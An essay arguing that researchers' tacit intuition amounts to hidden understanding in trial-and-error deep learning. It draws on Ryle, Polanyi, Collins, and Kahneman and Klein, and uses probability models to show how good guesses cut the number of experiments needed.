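# Researcher intuition as hidden understanding in trial-and-error machine learning

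## The claim that deep learning needs no understanding, and the reply

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which large neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Language models, image generators and most other prominent AI systems of the 2020s use it. Researchers developed its methods largely by trial and error, keeping the changes that helped, often without being able to explain why they did. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory to emerge but concede that theory so far plays little role in the field's daily practice.

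Some people conclude from this history that the growing complexity of AI systems need not slow AI research, because nobody needs to understand a network to improve it and machines can run trials too. Others reply that the trials were not random, because experienced researchers choose which experiments to run using judgment they can only partly put into words. On this view, the field has had understanding all along, but most of it has not been written down.

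### How a deep-learning experiment goes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a training run. The architecture is the chain of simple transformations that the network applies to its input. The data are the examples. The task is a formula for the loss, a score of how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule turns the loss into changes to the weights, and in its plainest form it reads

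θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the present weights, θ′ for the new ones, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. A computer repeats the step thousands or millions of times without anyone's help.

The formula does not specify the learning rate η, which sets how far each step goes. The researcher has to choose it before training starts. If η is too large, the loss fluctuates sharply or diverges, and if it is too small, the run ends before the network has learned much. Settings chosen before training are called hyperparameters, and they also include the number of layers and the spread of the random initial weights.

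So the researcher adjusts everything except the weights, which the computer adjusts. The researcher changes the design or the settings, trains the network, tests it on unseen data, keeps the change if the score has improved, and then tries another. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small version of this loop with an AI agent in the researcher's place. As the blogger turab45 describes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent edits a file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. The agent keeps its edit if that number has fallen and otherwise restores the old code. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

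No step in this loop explains why an edit worked. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this sets deep learning apart from older engineering. Aircraft makers use theory to constrain their designs before testing them, whereas in deep learning testing takes the place of theory. Researchers use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) both to judge how good a system is and to decide which version to develop further, so they can improve systems quickly without explaining what they are improving.

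### The complexity brake and a way round it

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay disputing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045, in which machines would surpass human intelligence and progress would accelerate uncontrollably. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because each advance in understanding or building intelligence is harder than the last. In the passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that studying a natural system more deeply keeps requiring more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example is the brain, where evolution shaped each structure for a particular job, so researchers cannot learn how one part works and apply that to the rest, as they can with a computer's identical transistors.

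AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's essay into steps. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045, but the complexity brake is a reason to expect it to slow down.

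In an early answer, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that the singularity does not require understanding, because brain scanners keep improving and a detailed enough scan would give a working model of a mind that nobody could explain. The deep learning argument is similar, but it applies to building a system from scratch rather than copying a mind. If builders can score every candidate, they do not have to know why some work better than others.

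Events since 2011 have favoured this answer. Simon and colleagues write that neural networks now do a wide array of tasks at a superhuman level, yet no unified framework explains why or how, and the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. This rules out a strict complexity brake, the idea that building has to wait for scientific understanding. MIT Technology Review (2024) also attributed the field's rapid advances more to trial and error than to understanding. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin told the magazine that people try one trick after another, some of them important and some probably not.

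### Alchemy and steam engines

Deep-learning researchers had already argued over whether this was a respectable way to work. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, though they also believed they could make gold. He wanted the systems that govern health care and public debate to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

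Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He compared researchers who confine themselves to methods they can prove theorems about to people who look for their car keys under the street light although they lost them somewhere else. He also recalled that the field had once dropped neural networks for over ten years because they lacked theoretical guarantees, even though they worked. A theorist's blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, agreed with LeCun where the goal is practical, but defended working on problems that theory can handle when the goal is to understand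 the field.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their first statements suggest. Within hours, Rahimi explained that the rigor he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems", and LeCun agreed that such theorems would be good to have but doubted that simple ones exist for neural networks. Both assumed that understanding means explicit theory, the kind that one person can write down and another can check. Rahimi complained that this theory was missing, while LeCun expected it to come later.

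The history of technology gives some reason to doubt that theory is the only kind of understanding. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column that takes LeCun's side, gives the example of ships. For thousands of years, people built better and better hulls without the equations of fluid flow, relying on "empirical knowledge and experience" rather than choosing shapes at random.

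### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for research without understanding runs as follows.

1. Deep learning advances by trials: someone chooses a change, trains, measures, and keeps or discards.
2. No step of a trial requires an understanding of why a design works.
3. Machines can therefore carry out every step, and they can run more trials as compute grows, compute being the processor time available for experiments.
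4. The complexity brake slows only work that depends on understanding.
5. So the growing complexity of AI systems will not slow AI research once machines do it.

The first premise is a little too strong. Nguyen points to scaling laws, formulas fitted to past runs that predict a network's final loss from its size, data and compute, which lets a laboratory estimate the result of a huge run before paying for it. Mathematical work on very wide networks also predicts how the best learning rate changes with model size. Both are explicit theory and save trials, but they cover only some of the choices. Nguyen finds no predictive principles for hyperparameters in general, and practitioners rely on "extensive search, manual tuning, and expert intuition".

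The inference from the fourth premise to the conclusion also has a gap. Larger systems may make each trial more expensive, which would slow research whether or not it requires understanding.

The reply from intuition goes for the second premise. Training, measuring and comparing scores may well need no understanding. Choosing what to try is a different kind of step, and the description of the loop passes over it in a word. Suppose a network has ten settings and each can take five values. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and at twelve experiments an hour an agent like Karpathy's would need more than ninety years to try them all. Anyone who gets a good result in one night has skipped almost everything, and must have had some way of deciding what to skip. (Luck is one such way. If good combinations are common, a random draw will soon find one, so the reply also has to assume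 that good designs are rare, or that experts reach better ones sooner.)

*You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on research in general, separates three factors that the second premise treats as one. How much researchers find out depends on how many experiments they complete (throughput), how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. The argument from trial and error accounts only for throughput.

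Practitioners say that choosing what to try matters a great deal. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training, starts from the observation that top researchers can often predict, before running anything, how a change in architecture or hyperparameters will affect training stability and final performance. Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, written by five experienced engineers and researchers, reports a very large gap between the results of experts and those of less skilled people using methods that look similar. If the trial-and-error loop alone determined the results, people who run the same loop should get similar ones.

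The playbook offers this testimony as opinion, without measurements, and adds that experts readily admit some of their habits may lack a good justification. The gulf it describes could also come from cleaner code or more patient debugging. Even if experts do have a large advantage in choosing experiments, whether that amounts to understanding depends on what one makes of tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

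### What would settle it

The reply could be true of people but not of machines, so it is best divided into three questions. The answers bear on whether an intelligence explosion is likely, meaning a process in which AI systems improve AI research, which yields better AI systems, with each round faster than the last.

Experts may remember the guesses that worked and forget the others, so their intuition may be less accurate than it seems, or not real at all. One could test it by having them predict the results of experiments they have not seen and comparing their accuracy with chance. If they do no better than chance, the second premise stands and the complexity brake does not apply to research done by machines. An explosion would then still need a great deal of compute, because nobody, human or machine, would have shown a way to get more out of each trial than blind search does.

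Even if experts do predict well, an automated researcher, meaning an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments in a loop, might not need the same ability if it can make up for poor choices by running more trials. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, gives some evidence that it does need it. The systems did worst at the stages that call for scientific judgment, such as planning and evaluating results. In one project, the task had continuous controls, but the system chose a model built for discrete inputs as its baseline. However, four attempts are few, and bad programming can produce a weak result as easily as bad choices can. To separate the two, *TasteVal* (2026) has the AI model under test describe experiments in general terms, without ever writing or seeing the code, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Each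 run gets 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre processor. The test isolates part of research taste, meaning judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

If machines can do without researchers' intuition, the course of an intelligence explosion would depend mainly on the supply of processors. If they do need it, more compute would produce many poor experiments, and the complexity brake would return in an altered form, with research moving only as fast as good judgment becomes available. Most real cases probably lie between the two. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly insight and experiments depend on each other.

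The last question is whether machines can learn the intuition from data. Published papers are a poor source because, according to the Google playbook, researchers gloss over the process that led to the final result in order to tell a cleaner story. A language model that reads the papers therefore gets the results but little of the process. Records of the runs themselves, including failures, would be a better source. If neither source is enough, human experts remain the bottleneck to an explosion, however many processors a laboratory owns.

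If the records are enough for machines to acquire researchers' judgment and keep improving it, the reply from intuition no longer gives a reason to expect slow progress. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* considers an explosion driven by research taste alone, and argues that even if taste is not sufficient, gains in taste would add to gains in speed, coding ability and the number of copies running. An intelligence explosion that depends on understanding would then be possible, although the complexity brake might still slow it if each generation of systems makes good judgment harder to acquire. The machines' understanding, like researchers' intuition, might be something that no person could put into words.

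## What tacit knowledge is and when it counts as understanding

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can know something without being able to say it. Many assumed that an action is intelligent only if thinking guides it, so anyone who acts intelligently must first have the right truths in mind. If they were right, a researcher who picks good experiments but cannot explain why is either lucky or holds the reasons in some hidden form.

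### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against this assumption in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and held that no collection of facts amounts to a skill. His main argument is a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered the right rule. Considering a rule is also an act that people can do well or stupidly, so doing it well would require first considering another rule, and so on without end. No intelligent act could begin. But people do act intelligently, so some intelligent acts must need no theorising beforehand.

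Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position. Similarly, a written guide to training networks can list remedies for an unstable run, but the reader has to recognise which kind of instability it is. Ryle thought that in science generally, good experimentalists show their skill by making experiments rather than by reciting maxims about them, and that a scientist is "primarily a knower-how" who acquires facts by using that skill.

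Ryle held that one can always explain in principle why a skilled person tends to succeed, even if nobody can do so in practice. He also distinguished skill from habit. Unlike a recruit learning to read maps, a circus seal drilled to perform a complicated trick does not learn what a mistake is or how to correct one. By that test, a researcher who always uses the learning rate a supervisor once recommended has a habit, while one who can tell when that value will fail has a skill. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, objects that Ryle confuses two senses of "automatic": doing something well without paying attention to it, and getting it wrong for lack of attention. If Hertzberg is right, we can learn little from how quickly a researcher chooses, and have to look at how the choices turn out.

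Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge, and Snowdon (2003) questions Ryle's evidence that it is. The reply from intuition does not depend on how that dispute is settled, because it requires only the weaker claim that people can have knowledge they are unable to state. That claim could be true even if all knowledge were knowledge of facts.

### Knowing more than one can tell

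The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962) begins *Tacit Knowing* with the claim that there are things we know but cannot tell, and his first example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and can do so even if their theory of it is entirely wrong.

According to Polanyi, we know some things by attending to them and others by relying on them while we attend to something else. Batsmen watch the ball and rely on the bat, and if they look at the bat they miss the stroke. Similarly, we recognise a face by relying on features that we could not list. The British police kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others. Polanyi also gives the example of medical students, who can learn the symptoms of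 a disease from a textbook but learn to identify it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. A researcher who glances at a falling loss curve and says that the run will fail may be doing something similar.

He also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw one of those syllables, but when asked which syllables led to shocks, they named the wrong ones. So even when an expert's intuition is good, the expert's account of how it works is weak evidence of how it actually works.

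Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge covers bodily skills and recognition. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, it also includes the informed guesses and hunches that people follow when they explore. These guesses and hunches matter most for choosing experiments.

### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists try to pass on tacit knowledge. He followed the spread of the TEA laser, a carbon-dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length.

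Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by exchanging staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

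Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) gives an example of what the papers left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, which was big and heavy, on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current), so the laser did not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

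The experts did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked. One of the laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

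The laboratories were competing, and some of their silence was deliberate. One scientist said he had always told the truth but not the whole truth. This weakens the case, since leaving a crucial detail out of a paper on purpose doesn't show that it couldn't be written down. Collins also admits that the example is unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was too new for its skills to be part of anyone's training. He gives a second example in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), which describes Russian measurements on sapphire that other scientists spent years trying to repeat. He again found that personal contact was important, but he also suggested that adding a little to experimental reports would help others repeat the work, which implies that some of the missing knowledge could have been written down.

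### Three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unspoken because they are keeping it secret, or because the expert does not realize the learner needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Taber (2013), describing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, says Collins compares the people in a society to the neurons in a brain.

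Looking back on the laser builders in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins conceded that a lot of what they knew was relational. He thinks science can in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but deciding how far a loaf may fall short depends on what the baker's society accepts.

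Somatic tacit knowledge hardly arises in machine learning, because researchers run their experiments by typing. Much of their know-how must be relational, such as which settings they tried before the published ones, or which warning in a log they have learned to ignore. This knowledge could go into a written record if anyone kept one. The best candidates for collective knowledge are standards, such as what counts as a fair comparison between two designs, or how surprising a result has to be before it deserves a month's work. If researchers' intuition is mostly relational, better records would do much to help machines learn it.

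### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists have a more down-to-earth account of the source of such knowledge, which began with chess. Grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often do not consider the best moves at all. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his colleague William Chase estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

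The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept Simon's definition in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had long studied experts with good intuition. They wrote the article to find out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points.

Klein's best-known subjects, fire crew commanders, usually thought of only one course of action, although he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying out the action, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another only if they could not fix the first. This is an extreme form of pruning (discarding candidates without trying them), because most of the bad options never come to mind.

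Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are an even better example of people who had real knowledge before anyone wrote it down. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers took them through particular incidents in detail and drew out a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

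Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuition is worth trusting only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An environment can be regular enough even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good bets win more often, though any one of them may lose. Stock picking lacks valid cues because the price already reflects any public information that would help. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because confidence often comes from how well the evidence fits together, and even thin evidence can fit together very well.

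### Small runs and large runs

Only some machine-learning research passes this test. Small training runs meet both conditions well. The agent in Karpathy's loop gets a score every five minutes, so a person who watched a few weeks of such runs would see thousands of results. The environment also has regularities. For example, a learning rate that is far too high ruins different runs in much the same way. The same design gives slightly different scores from different random starting weights, but practice can overcome this kind of uncertainty, as it can in poker.

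Large runs may be just as regular, but few people get the chance to learn from them. A laboratory's biggest runs can take weeks or months, so even a senior researcher sees few of them. Several things usually change from one run to the next, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Researchers have long practice on small runs, and they carry the intuition they developed there over to large ones. Kahneman and Klein warn about this situation, which they call fractionated expertise. People who are skilled at one task have to judge a neighbouring one where they have no real skill, and neither they nor onlookers can easily tell where their skill ends.

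They recommend using a formula when cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, mechanical prediction beat expert judgment in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in 8. Formulas do better partly because they are consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. This is a reason to trust scaling laws over hunches when a laboratory plans a very large training run, at least for the quantities those laws cover.

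Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues, and he did not wash his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Researchers can make a milder version of this mistake when they believe in a new design and spend longer tuning it than the old one. If the new design then scores higher, the score seems to confirm their belief.

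### How researchers describe it

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, describes research taste in terms close to the psychologists'. One main ingredient is a gut feeling about whether a direction is promising or a dead end. Nanda compares acquiring this feeling to training a network, which starts with poor settings and improves as it sees examples. For a researcher, the examples are research outcomes. The other main ingredient is an explicit framework of knowledge about how the models work, what earlier research found, and what each technique can reveal. The framework lets a researcher explain why something feels wrong, and sometimes overrule the feeling.

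Nanda also agrees with Kahneman and Klein about feedback. Researchers can learn within hours or days whether they designed an experiment well, but they may wait months to find out whether the project was a good idea, so judgment about projects develops much more slowly. People generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct, and Nanda advises writing predictions down in advance and checking them.

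Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a very different account. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 what research taste is, he said that it varies between people and that he is guided by an aesthetic sense of how AI should be, which comes from thinking correctly about people. Artificial neurons feel right to him because the brain's great number of neurons probably matters, while its folds probably do not. He looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and "correct inspiration from the brain", and the more of these he finds together, the more confident he is.

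This confidence gives Sutskever what he calls a top-down belief, which keeps him going when experiments contradict him. This seems to be what Kahneman and Klein say not to trust, a feeling of certainty that comes from how well ideas fit together. But Sutskever has a practical reason for it, which is that a failed experiment may mean the idea is wrong or only that the code has a bug, and researchers often can't tell which from the data alone.

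A little arithmetic shows that he has a point. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the idea is right, and b the probability that a bug makes a right idea fail. Suppose that a wrong idea always fails. After one failure, the probability that the idea is right is

pb / (pb + 1 − p)

If b is 0.3, a researcher who starts out 90% sure should still be about 73% sure after one failure, and can reasonably keep debugging. One who starts at 50% should drop to about 23% and will probably give up. After three failures with unrelated bugs, even the first researcher should be down to about 20%. This calculation is only as reliable as the initial 90%, which is the judgment in question.

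Sutskever has a strong record. He co-authored GPT-3 and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. But interviewers seek out people whose convictions proved right. Others may have held equally beautiful beliefs through equally discouraging results and been wrong, and interviewers don't ask them about taste. Sutskever could also be like Polanyi's cyclist, excellent at judging experiments but mistaken about how he does it.

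### Predicting, explaining and changing

Even if researchers' intuition is often right, whether it amounts to understanding depends on which of several abilities "understanding" refers to. A researcher who looks at the settings for a planned run and says that it will diverge is making a prediction. Explaining the divergence would mean saying, for example, that the steps are so long that they overshoot the low point of the loss and land where the loss is higher. Knowing how to change the outcome is a separate ability. An example is knowing that the run will survive if it begins with short steps and lengthens them gradually.

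People can be able to predict, explain or control something without being able to do the other two. The nurses predicted infections they could not explain. The typhoid doctor predicted well, explained badly, and did terrible harm when he acted. The laser developer with four contradictory theories could make the laser work. A theorist may be able to explain why very large steps make training unstable without being able to say whether tomorrow's run will fail.

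The case for counting good prediction as understanding starts from Polanyi, who says that tacit knowing can be identified with understanding as long as understanding includes the practical comprehension shown in skilled performance. Ryle offers some support by distinguishing "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". For Ryle, someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out any other distance does not really know it. Similarly, a researcher who had only memorised old results could not predict what a new design will do. Making that prediction requires using the old results, which is closer to understanding than reciting them is.

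There is also a good argument that the ability to predict isn't understanding. A child can tell dogs from cats without knowing any zoology, and on Herbert Simon's account the nurse's intuition is similar. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 test scores to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the sums were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. Few people would say that a weighted sum understands psychosis. If researchers' intuition is only an ability to predict, a defender of trial and error can accept that it exists, fit a formula to it, and carry on without understanding anything.

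I think the second argument is right about prediction in general but misses that researchers mostly predict the effects of changes, such as doubling the number of layers or removing a component. The typhoid doctor went wrong because he never varied the one thing that mattered, whether he washed his hands. Researchers vary things on purpose all the time, so some of what they learn is about causes. Someone who can correctly predict what a new change will do knows how to alter the outcome, at least within familiar territory, even without an explanation. An explanation mainly adds some warning of where that territory ends.

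If researchers' intuition is accurate, deep learning has not advanced by blind search. Researchers could still have improved networks without being able to explain them, and by their own account they did. Whether intuition counts as understanding, or only the ability to explain does, matters little for the complexity brake, because intuition could become harder to acquire just as easily as theory could.

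### Collins's objection, and what would count against it

If the ability is only recognition, a machine should be able to learn it from enough examples. Collins disagrees about collective knowledge, which people acquire by living among others who have it, the way they learn a language. He says we should not speak of machines as having knowledge at all, because they do not share our social life. On this view, an automated researcher could learn every result in the field and still lack the sense of what is worth doing with them.

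His 1974 paper contains an early version of the argument. Anyone who can do algebra knows that x means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for anything, and that it may stand for different things in different equations. Collins says that a full list of such rules begins to look like a list of every use of x that anyone has ever made, which would be no guide to the next one. Language models are a serious problem for this argument, because they learn from something very like that list and use x correctly in equations that were not in their training text. Collins could answer that people wrote all the text, so the models still depend on a community they do not belong to. That may be true, but it would still mean that reading what a community has written can replace much of the experience of living in it.

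The objection is still worth testing on research. Among people, the clearest counter-evidence would be a laboratory that builds a difficult device from documents alone. Collins never ruled this out. He mentions an unusually detailed article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group was trying to build the laser from this article, but began by telephoning its authors.

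The test for machines would be whether an automated researcher that learns only from papers and records of experiments can choose experiments as well as experienced insiders do. How much its success would show depends on the task. Anyone could tell when a TEA laser was working, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins went on to study the search for gravitational waves, he found physicists who could not agree on whether a detector worked, because they disagreed about whether there was anything for it to detect. Choosing experiments to lower a network's loss is like the laser case, since success can be read from the score, and a machine could succeed without sharing the community's standards. Deciding which problems are worth the effort is more like the search for gravitational waves. Success there would be strong evidence against Collins's view, provided that he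 or his supporters say beforehand what evidence they would accept. Otherwise they could always reply that whatever the machine learned must have been relational knowledge after all.

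## How a good guess cuts the number of experiments

Accurate intuition reduces the number of experiments a researcher needs, and elementary probability is enough to calculate by how much. The reduction can be large even when the intuition is far from perfect, but a researcher who mistakenly rules out good designs may never find one.

### Searching at random

A network with twenty yes-or-no design choices, such as whether to lower the learning rate as training goes on, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs. At twelve experiments an hour, the pace of Karpathy's loop, trying them all would take about ten years.

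A search can stop much sooner if many designs are good enough. Suppose that a fraction p of the designs is good and that the search picks designs at random. Each trial misses with probability 1 − p, so n trials all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of the designs are good, the search needs 59 trials, or about five hours. If 0.1% are good, it needs 2,995 trials, or a little over ten days. The total number of designs does not appear in the formula, so a space a thousand times as large would take no longer to search if the same fraction of it were good.

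In practice, the fraction of good designs shrinks as more choices matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each important setting has to fall in the right half of its range and the other settings make no difference. With three important settings, one design in eight is good, and random search needs 23 trials. By the same formula, ten important settings would need 3,067 trials, and each additional one would double that number. Unimportant settings don't add to the number of trials random search needs, whereas a search that goes through every combination in turn wastes most of its trials on them.

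### What pruning saves

Suppose a researcher rules out nine tenths of the designs without running any experiments and loses no good ones. The fraction of good designs rises from 0.1% to 1%, the number of trials needed falls from 2,995 to 299, and the time falls from ten days to about one.

Someone who knows the right answer to three or four of the important yes-or-no choices, and has no idea about the rest, saves about nine tenths of the work. Settling three choices removes seven eighths of the search space, and settling four removes fifteen sixteenths.

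Pruning can help even if it discards some good designs. If the researcher keeps a tenth of the space but only half of the good designs, 0.5% of the remaining designs are good, and 598 trials are enough, still only a fifth as many as without pruning. In general, pruning helps whenever it keeps a larger share of the good designs than of the whole space.

### When the good designs are in the part thrown away

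A researcher who discards nine tenths of the designs may lose all the good ones if they have something in common, such as an unusual component that the researcher dismisses. If there is a 20% chance of this, the chance of success cannot exceed 80%, however many trials the researcher runs in the remaining tenth.

Whether that matters depends on the number of trials. With 299 trials, the researcher who pruned has a 76% chance of success, compared with 26% for random search over the whole space. Random search becomes equally likely to succeed at about 1,600 trials, and more likely beyond that. A researcher who can run only a few hundred trials should therefore act on this doubtful intuition, while one who can run several thousand should use at least some of them to search the discarded part.

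Wrongly discarded ideas are also hard to learn from, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose and carry out changes to working solutions for data-science competitions. They asked five models, including those three, to predict the effect of each change, and compared the predictions with the results. One change that could have been wrongly discarded was to a program that identifies dog breeds. It made a penalty on large weights ten times as strong in the classifier that supplies the network's starting weights. GPT-6 Astra had proposed it as a plausible change that would make the score worse. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate predictor of the five, expected the score to fall by 1.29 standard deviations, measured against the usual spread of changes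 on that task, but it rose by 1.00.

A laboratory that ran only the ideas Opus favoured would have dropped this one and never learned of the mistake. Researchers who use intuition to choose which ideas to test likewise find out which ones they overrated but not which ones they underrated, so they get only half the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

### Running the idea at the top of the list

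Researchers often rank their ideas by promise and test the top one. The benefit of ranking depends on the correlation r between predicted and actual gains, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. Bansal and colleagues use a simple Gaussian model, in which gains are normally distributed. In this model, the top-ranked idea yields on average r times the gain of the best idea on the list, with both gains measured relative to the average idea.

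The result takes only a few lines to derive. Measure all gains in standard deviations from the average, and write the true gain T of an idea as

T = rP + √(1 − r²) E

Here P is the predicted gain, scaled to have the same spread as T, and E is everything about the idea that the predictor misses. E averages zero and is independent of P. Let m(N) be the average of the largest of N random draws from the normal curve. The researcher picks the idea with the highest P among N ideas, and that P averages m(N). The idea's E still averages zero because the choice depended only on P, so the expected gain is r × m(N). Someone who could see the true gains would pick the highest T and gain m(N) on average, so the ratio of the researcher's expected gain to theirs is r.

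m(N) has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for N up to 200. The value is 1.16 for five draws, 1.27 for six, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.25 for fifty. With r = 0.7, about what Bansal and colleagues measured for their best model, one guided run from 16 candidates gains 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24. A researcher choosing at random would have to run five or six ideas and keep the best to do as well.

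For longer lists, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates m(N) as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. A guided run then gains 2.27, about as much as the best of 50 random runs. The table shows how many random runs match one guided run at different levels of accuracy.

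| Correlation r | Choosing from 16 candidates | Choosing from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.5 | about 3 | about 12 |
| 0.7 | 5 to 6 | about 50 |
| 0.9 | about 11 | about 340 |

A researcher with poor judgment gains little from a long list of ideas. With r = 0.3, choosing from a thousand ideas saves only two or three runs. Because m(N) grows so slowly, a small improvement in judgment can help as much as adding a great many ideas. At 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as lengthening the list to more than 20,000.

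These gains are relative to the average idea, which may well make the network worse. If the average idea lowers the score by 1.5 standard deviations, a guided choice from 16 ideas with r = 0.7 still lowers it slightly on average. The researcher would then need several guided runs to find an improvement, though fewer than if they picked ideas at random.

### The same arithmetic in drug discovery

Drug companies screen huge collections of molecules for the few that will work in patients. Scannell and Bosley modelled this search with the same kind of mathematics in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between a laboratory screen and the results in patients by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, even screening several thousand times as many molecules hardly helped.

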